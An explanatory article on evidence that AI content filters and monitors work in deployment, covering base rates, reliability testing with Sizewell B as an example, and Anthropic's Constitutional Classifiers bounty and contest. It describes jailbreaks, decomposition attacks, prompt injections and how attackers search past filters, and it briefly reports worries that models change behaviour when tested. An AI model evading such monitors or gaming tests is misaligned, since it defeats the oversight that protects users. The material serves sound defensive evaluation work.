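# How to show that an AI content filter or monitor works in deployment

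## What it means for a filter or monitor to work, and what counts as evidence

Companies that offer AI systems to the public add safeguards, which are measures that keep the systems from causing harm. Content filters and monitors are two kinds of safeguard that operate while people are using the system. A content filter is software that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as forbidden, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. A monitor is software that watches conversations, or the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser), and flags suspicious ones for review or interruption. The distinction is not sharp, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats input and output filters as the most basic monitors.

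Most filters and monitors are classifiers, which give a piece of text a score and compare it with a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs and how Google DeepMind built monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks. One design uses a second language model to judge every conversation, which can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A far cheaper design is the activation probe, a small model that reads the internal numerical states the main model already computes. Kramár and colleagues got good results from a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, fewer than a tenth of the total, to a language model. Every design requires someone to choose a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more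 harmless ones.

### Three claims behind the word "works"

A developer who says a filter works may mean that it classifies a test set correctly, that it catches harmful cases in real use, or that it reduces harm. People often infer one of these claims from another, although each needs its own evidence.

To test how well a filter or monitor classifies examples, someone collects a set of them, labels each as harmful or harmless, and counts how often the software's output matches the labels. Even when done very carefully, this measures performance only on that set. Kramár and colleagues, for example, kept separate test sets for false alarms (including long stretches of random traffic) and for misses (including existing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a safeguard). They shared no prompts between training and testing, and they made every test set differ in kind from the training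 data.

To claim that a monitor works in real use, one must also show that the test cases resemble what users send and that the verdict comes in time to act on. Pramod and colleagues studied timing with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests (a decomposition attack). In others, an outsider plants an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection). In the harmful transcripts, they marked the window from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the final goal. A flag before the window interrupts the agent too early, and a flag after it comes too late to prevent the harm, such as the theft of passwords.

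The better monitors did well on AUC, a conventional measure of the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions reached 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections. Yet on the same transcripts, every monitor tested was poor at placing its first flag inside the window on decomposition attacks, so even in the laboratory a high AUC did not ensure timely detection.

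A safeguard reduces harm if less harm occurs than would have occurred without it. A blocked user may give up, switch to another company's model, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. Some blocked users could never have acted on the answer anyway. The filter records one successful block in each case, so a count of blocks cannot distinguish between them.

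### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence for these claims falls roughly into three families: laboratory tests, operational trials and track records.

In laboratory tests, testers record the safeguard's verdicts on cases that somebody chose or made. These include cases from red-teaming, in which people are paid or invited to try to defeat a safeguard and find its weaknesses. The testers usually know the correct verdicts and can include as many harmful cases as they like, but they do not see the people who will later use the system.

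Operational trials test the safeguard on real traffic for a limited time, with planned measurements. A common form is shadow deployment, in which the operator records the safeguard's verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. Such a trial shows how many flags real users will set off, but not how many harmful conversations the safeguard misses.

A safeguard's track record is its history of successes and failures in real use, including any known incidents. It is the only type of evidence that can show actual harm. A clean record may mean that the safeguard is good, that nobody attacked it, or that nobody noticed its failures. Statisticians have worked out how long a failure-free record must be to support a given claim.

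*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence more finely, into seven families that include empirical tests, expert judgement, formal methods and field data. The families are meant to be combined in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting.

### The basic measures

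All scoring starts from ground truth, the correct verdict on a case, against which the safeguard's verdict is scored. Given ground truth, four quantities describe most of what matters:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the safeguard catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.
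- The base rate is how common harmful cases are in the traffic as a whole.

Recall concerns only the harmful cases and the false-positive rate only the harmless ones, so neither changes when the mix of the two changes. Precision does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, gives the relation, here with π for the base rate:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

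A filter's precision is the fraction of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged, divided by the fraction that is flagged.

Ground truth is often hard to establish. Human annotators who rated *PreAct-Bench* cases on a scale from 0 to 5 reached an average agreement coefficient of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance. In cybersecurity, Kramár and colleagues note, harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from network defenders. The correct verdict also depends on whose rules apply. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, write that one of the two main reasons safety classifiers fail in deployment is that the classifier learned one policy in training and the company that deploys it wants another.

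### A good filter with a bad flag queue

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would look excellent in a laboratory report. The table compares the filter's results on this traffic with those it would get on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases.

| | Live traffic | Balanced test set |
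|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless cases | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Harmful cases caught | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless cases wrongly flagged | about 5,000 | 5 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 99.5% |

The filter is the same in each column. In live traffic, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a small error rate on harmless conversations produces far more false flags than correct ones, although the filter catches a high share of the harmful conversations. About one flag in 54 is a real case, and reviewing the whole queue at five minutes a flag would take about 425 hours.

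Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show whether the filter works. The filter scores 99.5% on the live traffic, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. To make half of the flags correct at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to roughly 0.0095%, less than a fiftieth of its current value.

Whether a precision of 1.9% is bad depends on what follows a flag. If the filter only declines to answer, it wrongly refuses about one harmless conversation in 200, which a company might accept. If every flag led to an account ban, the company would ban thousands of innocent customers along with fewer than a hundred guilty ones. A second check can raise precision. If a slower classifier re-reads only the flagged cases, again with a recall of 95% but with a false-positive rate of 5% on this harder material, about 90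 harmful and 250 harmless cases remain flagged. Precision rises to 26%, but the system misses five more harmful cases.

A filter's precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if its detection and false-positive rates stay the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% when one in a thousand is, but its AUC is the same in both cases. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, shows that the base rate also affects which system looks better. If 1% of images are synthetic, a single detector has a precision of 57% and an ensemble of several detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

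So a precision figure means little without the base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that misbehave, reports that its best monitor reaches a precision of about 60% "even at realistic base rates", with a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. That base rate is 8.1%, the share of bad cases in its own test set. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would raise roughly 590 alerts for each harmful case it caught. Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting recall at a fixed limit on the false-positive rate, which is sounder. But their limit is a rate below 10%, which would still allow nearly 100,000 false flags on the million conversations above.

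Real base rates are rarely known accurately, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of them. They are uncertain partly because missed cases are hard to find. In the example, the filter let through about 995,000 conversations, five of them harmful. A reviewer who read a random 10,000 of these would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding any of the five. Live traffic therefore gives a decent estimate of precision, since reviewers can check the flags, but almost no direct estimate of recall. To estimate recall, developers mostly rely on laboratory tests, where they know the number of harmful cases because they put them there.

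### Why deployment differs from the laboratory

Recall measured in the laboratory carries over to deployment only if conditions stay similar, and there are several reasons to expect they won't.

Traffic in deployment differs from the data used in development. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, which are common in production, so they had to design new kinds of probe. Traffic also keeps changing after launch. In tests with four safety classifiers, the shift detector in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) raised an alarm after the onset of a shift in 91.5% of trials, and a false alarm in 5.6% of matched streams that contained no shift. Such an alarm shows that the traffic has changed, but not whether the safeguard has got worse. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of moderation for toxic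 content, notes that one can happen without the other, since a small rise in abuse aimed at one group may matter a great deal while the overall statistics barely move.

Attackers also change their approach when a filter refuses them, but a test set stays the same once it is finished. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers patch known attacks and attackers look for new ones. They cite one effort that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Because attackers adapt, Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overstate real safety.

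An AI agent may behave differently during a test, so a monitor's score on the test might not hold for what the agent does elsewhere. Evaluators quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, worry that models increasingly notice tests and change their behaviour to pass them. The UN's scientific panel on AI went further that month, leaving open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The passage appears in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

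Developers revise the model and the filter, sometimes separately, so a test result applies only to the versions tested together. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated what might happen when a model changes but its filter does not. The experimenters trained a simple classifier on a language model's numerical representations of online comments, then shifted those representations slightly. AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.4975, no better than guessing. Because the shift was artificial and the classifier basic, the size of the drop is a poor guide to how any commercial filter would perform. But the result does show that a filter can fail completely even when nobody has changed it. Lee and colleagues add that a company building on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, or even know that it has.

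Finally, the filter is one part of a larger system, so a test of the filter alone doesn't show how well the whole system works. There may also be a model trained to refuse harmful requests, a second filter, human reviewers and a team that bans accounts, which Bengio and colleagues call "defence-in-depth". Together these can stop more misuse than the filter would alone. Suppose a filter catches only half of harmful conversations and the company bans an account at the first catch. If misses were independent, someone who needed ten conversations would get through all ten about once in a thousand attempts. But misses have no particular reason to be independent. A person with a universal jailbreak, one method of getting past a safeguard that works for nearly all forbidden requests, succeeds in the tenth conversation for the same reason as in the first. The system can also do worse than the filter,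 for example when tired reviewers dismiss the one real case in 54.

### How little is known about real use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, names "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses" as a key challenge for policymakers. It adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. A few months earlier, the report's *Second Key Update* (2025) had similarly found that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies over time and between applications.

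Elsewhere Bengio and colleagues call content filters "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. This is in some tension with the shortage of evidence. The praise is probably best read as a judgement about what filters can do, while the missing evidence is data on what they achieve across the many places where people use them.

Their evidence stops at December 2025, but later work has not closed the gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers about measuring AI systems after release. It concludes that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics, and that validated methods for measurement after release are still at an early stage.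 Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on running field studies and tracking incidents.

Bengio and colleagues observe that systems in mature safety-critical fields often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust assurances of that kind for AI.

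## The Sizewell B reactor's protection software and the limits of a clean record

More than thirty years ago, British engineers had to decide how far to trust the software in the protection system of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. The system reads measurements from the plant and shuts the reactor down when they indicate danger. Such a system rarely has to act, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. For a content filter, the demands are the harmful conversations, and the probability of failure on demand is one minus the filter's recall.

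### A software system with a hard-wired backup

Until the 1990s, some people in the British nuclear industry thought safety equipment should be simple and hard-wired, with fixed circuits and no program. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (1997), in *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications*, took this view seriously but also listed the advantages of computers. They can check their own circuits continuously, calculate quantities that help detect danger, and reduce the risk of fire because they need fewer cables. Canada's CANDU reactors had used computers to decide on shutdowns since the early 1980s. By 1991 these computers had run for a combined 288 years, and no computer failure in that time had made a necessary shutdown less likely.

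At Sizewell B, the automatic systems have the main responsibility for the first 30 minutes after a potentially hazardous situation begins, and the operators cannot override a shutdown during that time. There are two systems, a software-based primary and a hard-wired secondary. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the primary was to protect against all faults and the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults". The automatic shutdown therefore depended on software alone for the rarest faults.

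In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that the protection system as a whole needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. Nobody could claim that figure for the software. Their original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), cites British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assume a figure better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, and later guidance kept that limit. With the software at 10⁻⁴, a secondary system that failed once in 1,000 demands would bring the whole system to 10⁻⁷, provided that its failures were independent of the primary system's (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷).

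A minister told Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, would not allow fuel loading until it had approved a safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). Hunns and Wainwright (1992), in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*, describe a "special case procedure" that the inspectorate developed because software was so hard to assess. The evidence came partly from dynamic testing, in which engineers run the software and check its responses. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a programme that used a representative set of the equipment and a purpose-made test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

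Other evidence came from static analysis, in which analysts examine the code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work, which used a tool called MALPAS (Modern Power Systems, *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*). Static analysis can find faults that no test happens to trigger. But the Advisory Committee pointed out that such tools could read only a limited subset of programming languages, so analysts often had to translate the code first, which could introduce mistakes.

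*Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the British Computer Society, in an open letter to the inspectorate, called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program 100,000 lines long. The society also found gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification, and it suggested upgrading the hard-wired secondary system. A manager at Nuclear Electric, the company building the plant, replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. Two months later a minister told Parliament that the inspectorate saw no new safety issues in the letter (Hansard, 1993). So both sides relied on the secondary system, but they disagreed about how much it had to make up for possible faults in the software.

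### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose software fails on a fraction p of demands. It passes n independent, randomly chosen tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bad software rarely passes a long run of tests, so a long clean run is evidence that the software is good.

To claim with confidence C that the probability of failure is at most p, testers need a run so long that software with a failure probability of exactly p would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C. Any worse software would complete it less often still. The required n therefore satisfies

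(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed probability of failure | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.0000001 (10⁻⁷) | about 30 million | about 46 million |

A claim ten times as strong needs about ten times as many tests. A plan that allows one failure needs more tests than one that allows none, about 6,600 to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001 at 99% confidence. That confidence level means that software worse than claimed would pass at most one time in 100. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that this particular software is good enough, since that also depends on how likely the software was to be good enough before testing.

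The formula requires three conditions that EDF Energy (2024) lists in slides on testing devices for nuclear plants. Testers must draw the tests at random from the operational profile, a model of the demands expected in real use. Each test's result must be independent of the others. Testers must also detect every failure, which needs an oracle, a reliable source of ground truth. A fourth condition is that the software stays the same during the tests and afterwards.

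The same arithmetic applies to a record built up in service. ONR (2025), a document from Britain's current nuclear regulator about Sizewell B's third periodic safety review, which plants undergo about every ten years, mentions that the operator hopes to run the plant until 2055. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor had needed its protection system once a year for thirty years and that the system had worked every time. From those thirty demands, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that the probability of failure was below about 14%. Fewer than 500 well-made tests without a failure would support a claim more than ten times as strong.

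### Why testing cannot support the highest claims

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper asks how much anyone can conclude from software that has run without failure. They assume that failures arrive at a constant average rate, and they consider an observer who starts with no opinion about that rate. After a clean period of length t₀, the observer's probability that the software will also survive a further period t is

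t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a period without failures, the formula gives an even chance of at least one failure in a further period of the same length. The CANDU record covered 288 computer-years without an unsafe computer failure, so there was an even chance of at least one in the next 288. The Advisory Committee, whose study group Littlewood chaired, considered such operating records encouraging but far too short to show that a system was free of dangerous design faults.

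For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An observer with no prior opinion would have to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that the next billion hours would also be free of failure.

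Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or over 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

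Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for software that rarely receives inputs but is quick to test. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs only about 16 days of testing. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slower systems usually take longer over each input and somebody must also judge each answer. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The doubt was now whether the test harness and the oracle could be trusted.

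Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. For one set of test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini divided the total testing time by the average time to the next failure that the testing had achieved. The ratio rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130, so each further improvement required proportionally more testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

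Some engineers conclude that nobody should assign probabilities to design faults. The aviation standard of the time took roughly that approach to software, relying instead on good practice and documentation. In their 2011 reply, Littlewood and Strigini objected that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone states it as a number, and that good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable system. They also denied having set a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴. How strong a claim can be depends on the system and on the evidence its owners can feasibly collect.

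### Combining tests with other evidence

Besides testing, confidence can come from a team's success with similar systems or from a proof that the code matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten products, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of success on the eleventh at 11/12, or about 92%. A proof can contain mistakes, and even a correct one does not show that the specification describes what the plant needs. They concluded that combining the evidence supports claims of higher reliability, but not of the highest levels.

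Later researchers made the combination more rigorous. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure probability seemed before the tests, and revise it using the results. Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior, so in *conservative* Bayesian inference they state only the beliefs they can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that assessors then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and report the least favourable result.

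A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that analysis of the code justifies a belief θ that the software has no faults at all, and that the assessor will commit to nothing else. The worst prior places all the remaining belief on a failure probability just above the target p, because software like that is too bad to accept but still quite likely to survive the tests. After n clean tests, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is at least

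θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For p = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, a 90% prior belief that the software is fault-free reduces the number of tests needed to about 24,000. A 50% belief requires about 46,000, almost the same as the simple formula, and a 10% belief requires about 68,000. Under this method, good analysis can therefore reduce the testing needed, and the method also shows how much testing a sceptic would need.

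The method can also relax some assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) uses it to account for doubts about whether test results are independent. Salako warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

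AI filters benefit less from this than reactor software does. A filter with 95% recall has faults by definition, so nobody can start out believing that it might be perfect. If θ is zero, the formula above gives zero confidence however many tests the filter passes. Assessors would need to start from some other defensible belief, such as one about how well comparable filters performed after release, but few such records exist.

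### The same assumptions for an AI filter

Running enough tests is rarely the obstacle for AI filters, because they usually classify text quickly and developers do not expect a failure rate as low as one in ten million. To support a claim of 99% recall at 99% confidence, a filter must catch 459 harmful test conversations in a row, which takes little computing. Whether the result applies to deployment depends on the four conditions, each of which is harder for a filter to meet than for a reactor.

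Unlike reactor faults, attackers search for weaknesses in the system meant to stop them. Suppose a filter misses one harmful prompt in 10,000 when testers draw prompts at random. An attacker who uses a program to try 10,000 varied prompts has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, even if every attempt is a blind guess. Once the attacker reuses that prompt, the filter fails on nearly every prompt from that person, although its average failure rate on the test set has not changed. More tests from the same collection would only estimate that average more precisely. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Invited attacks, such as those on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, instead measure how much effort it takes to find a prompt that works.

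For users who do not try to evade the filter, developers could in principle test on a random sample of real harmful requests, but there may be too few. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 4,603 harmful requests means going through about 46 million conversations, and reviewers would have to identify the harmful ones without relying on the filter. A large company might manage that for a common kind of abuse, but not for attempts by skilled people to build a biological weapon, which may occur only a few times while a filter is in use. Testers can write as many imitations as they like, but the result then depends on how closely the imitations resemble real attempts.

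If a reactor fails to shut down, its instruments show it, whereas a filter's misses are hard to find in live traffic. If the company discovers only one miss in ten, a record of 4,603 harmful conversations without a known miss would support a failure probability of about 1%, rather than the 0.1% in the table. In practice nobody knows what share of misses is discovered, so a longer record doesn't solve the problem. The company needs a separate way to look for misses, as Anthropic does when it monitors live conversations.

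Independence is the easiest of the conditions to restore through better testing. Suppose a test set contains 4,600 prompts, made by wording each of 46 jailbreak methods in 100 ways. If all the wordings of a method succeed or fail together, the set is equivalent to only 46 independent tests. A clean result then shows, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 9.5%, a bound roughly a hundred times weaker than 4,600 independent tests would give. Another 100 wordings of each method would not improve the bound, but new methods from people who had not seen the old ones would.

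Finally, the filter has to stay the same. The Advisory Committee advised that the only safe course is often to treat a changed program as new and evaluate it again from the start. It cited a change to the software in American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing but brought down the long-distance network of the eastern seaboard for several hours. The committee was also wary of neural networks. A system that learns in use keeps changing, so its past good behaviour does not guarantee good behaviour in future.

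Developers often change a filter to block a newly discovered attack. If the service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful, the filter needs about 46 days to receive 4,603 real demands. A company that updates the filter every month would never complete the count, even if it could see every miss. Changes to the AI model behind the filter, or to the way people use the service, also interrupt the count.

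After each update, developers can rebuild part of the record by rerunning a stored set of tests overnight and replaying old conversations through the new version. But they cannot replay how users would have reacted to the new version's refusals, so the record against people who adapt has to start again. Keeping the old version to preserve its record would be worse, since known attacks would go on working. Some evidence may carry over if developers can show, with separate tests, that the update left most of the filter's behaviour unchanged.

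### A backup that fails for different reasons

Testing Sizewell B's protection system as a single unit would have taken about 46 million clean tests to show that it would fail only once in ten million demands, and the designers did not try to do this. Separate tests of two systems, one claimed to fail once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000, can support the same total with roughly 51,000 clean tests if the systems fail independently, though justifying that independence is the difficult part.

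Sizewell B's primary protection system had four redundant channels, an arrangement that protects well against a broken component. But a university case study for REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of research, explains that if a software fault stops one channel, it also stops every other channel running the same program.

Using different programs from separate teams helps, but less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per vote. If their failures are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². To find out by experiment, engineers would have to show that joint failures are extremely rare,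 which takes as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

One reason separate programs fail together, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two AI filters each miss 1% of easy attacks and 91% of hard ones, and one attack in ten is hard. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. If their failures were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. The actual figure would be about 8.3%, even if neither filter influenced the other, because most hard attacks get past both. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that diversity brings some improvement over a single version. The Advisory Committee accepted that too, but it rejected claims of extremely high reliability that rested on complete independence between software systems.

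A hard-wired backup is more plausibly independent of the primary system because it contains no program and can be much simpler. The two might still share a mistake, for example if the engineers misunderstood how the reactor behaves in some accident. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a control that does not have to interpret language. An agent without access to a company's password store cannot send the passwords to an attacker, even if the monitor misclassifies the attacker's message. Like Sizewell B's secondary system, such a control covers only some of the dangers. It cannot stop the model from writing a harmful answer based on what it learned in training, so the company still depends on the filter to catch those answers.

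## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from paid attackers to live traffic

Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since early 2025 it has published results from paid attackers, automated tests, a public contest and live traffic. It changed the filter between most of these tests, so each result applies to a particular version.

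### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains the filters. Developers first write a constitution, a set of plain-language rules on what the filter should block and allow. The rules on chemistry, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rewords these examples, and a language model generates new jailbreaks to add to them. Contractors supply harmless requests so that the filter also learns what to allow. Finally, the developers train a language model on all these examples to tell harmful text from harmless.

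With this method, developers can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating fresh examples, without waiting for real cases. But the ground truth comes from the rules and a language model's imitation of dangerous users, so the classifiers also need tests against people trying to beat them.

The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's input before Claude answered. The other read the answer as Claude wrote it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. In training, the developers penalised wrong estimates at every point in an answer, so that the classifier would learn to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. As training went on, they gradually shifted the penalty from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far,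 because in use a single estimate over the threshold ends the answer.

### A bounty on a prototype

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered all four kinds of weapon and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, through HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

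A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers. For most of the programme, participants could revise each report once, after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions to that standard, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with self-reported hours, which may have made it too high.

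The prototype also refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, because the researchers had prioritized robustness. Nearly all of that traffic must have been harmless. Attackers usually try to make harmful requests look harmless, which is much harder when the filter also refuses almost half of the harmless ones. The bounty shows that a filter can withstand a good deal of attack if its owner accepts such a high refusal rate, but no company selling a chat service would accept it.

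The bounty also tested the software around the classifiers. One report seemed at first to contain answers to every question, but the researchers traced this to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. Testing the classifiers on stored text would not have revealed the error.

### The version meant for use

To make a filter that customers could tolerate, Sharma and colleagues changed nearly everything that might affect the result. They based the new classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote rules about chemical weapons only, greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. The new classifiers guarded a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the bounty participants never attacked them.

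Anthropic's researchers tested the classifiers on machine-made jailbreaks, 10,000 of them according to the company's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They held out 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training data. The success rate on these attempts was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The researchers had removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so nearly every attempt tested the classifiers. But they chose the thresholds that gave the best detection rate on their own collection of jailbreaks, which may make the classifiers look slightly better than they are. All the attempts also sought answers to the same ten questions using combinations of a limited set of methods, so they amount to far fewer than 5,681 independent tests.

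In the one direct link between the bounty and the improved method, Sharma and colleagues trained improved classifiers on the prototype's broader subject and ran a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against them. Fewer prompts succeeded than against the prototype, although the new filter refused only about 1.74% of live traffic. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may not be fully representative, because participants had aimed those prompts at the prototype. Someone attacking the new filter would have seen its refusals and tried something else.

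To measure the burden on ordinary users, the researchers ran the chemical-weapons version on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be zero. With so few cases, it could also be noticeably higher than the measured figure.

### A week of public attacks

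From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind Constitutional Classifiers. The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants (apparently only those who passed the first level), more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. It did not state exactly which classifiers it used, though the subject matches that of the version meant for deployment.

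Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic points out that the contest was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real weapon-maker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated persistent attackers and fixed weaknesses.

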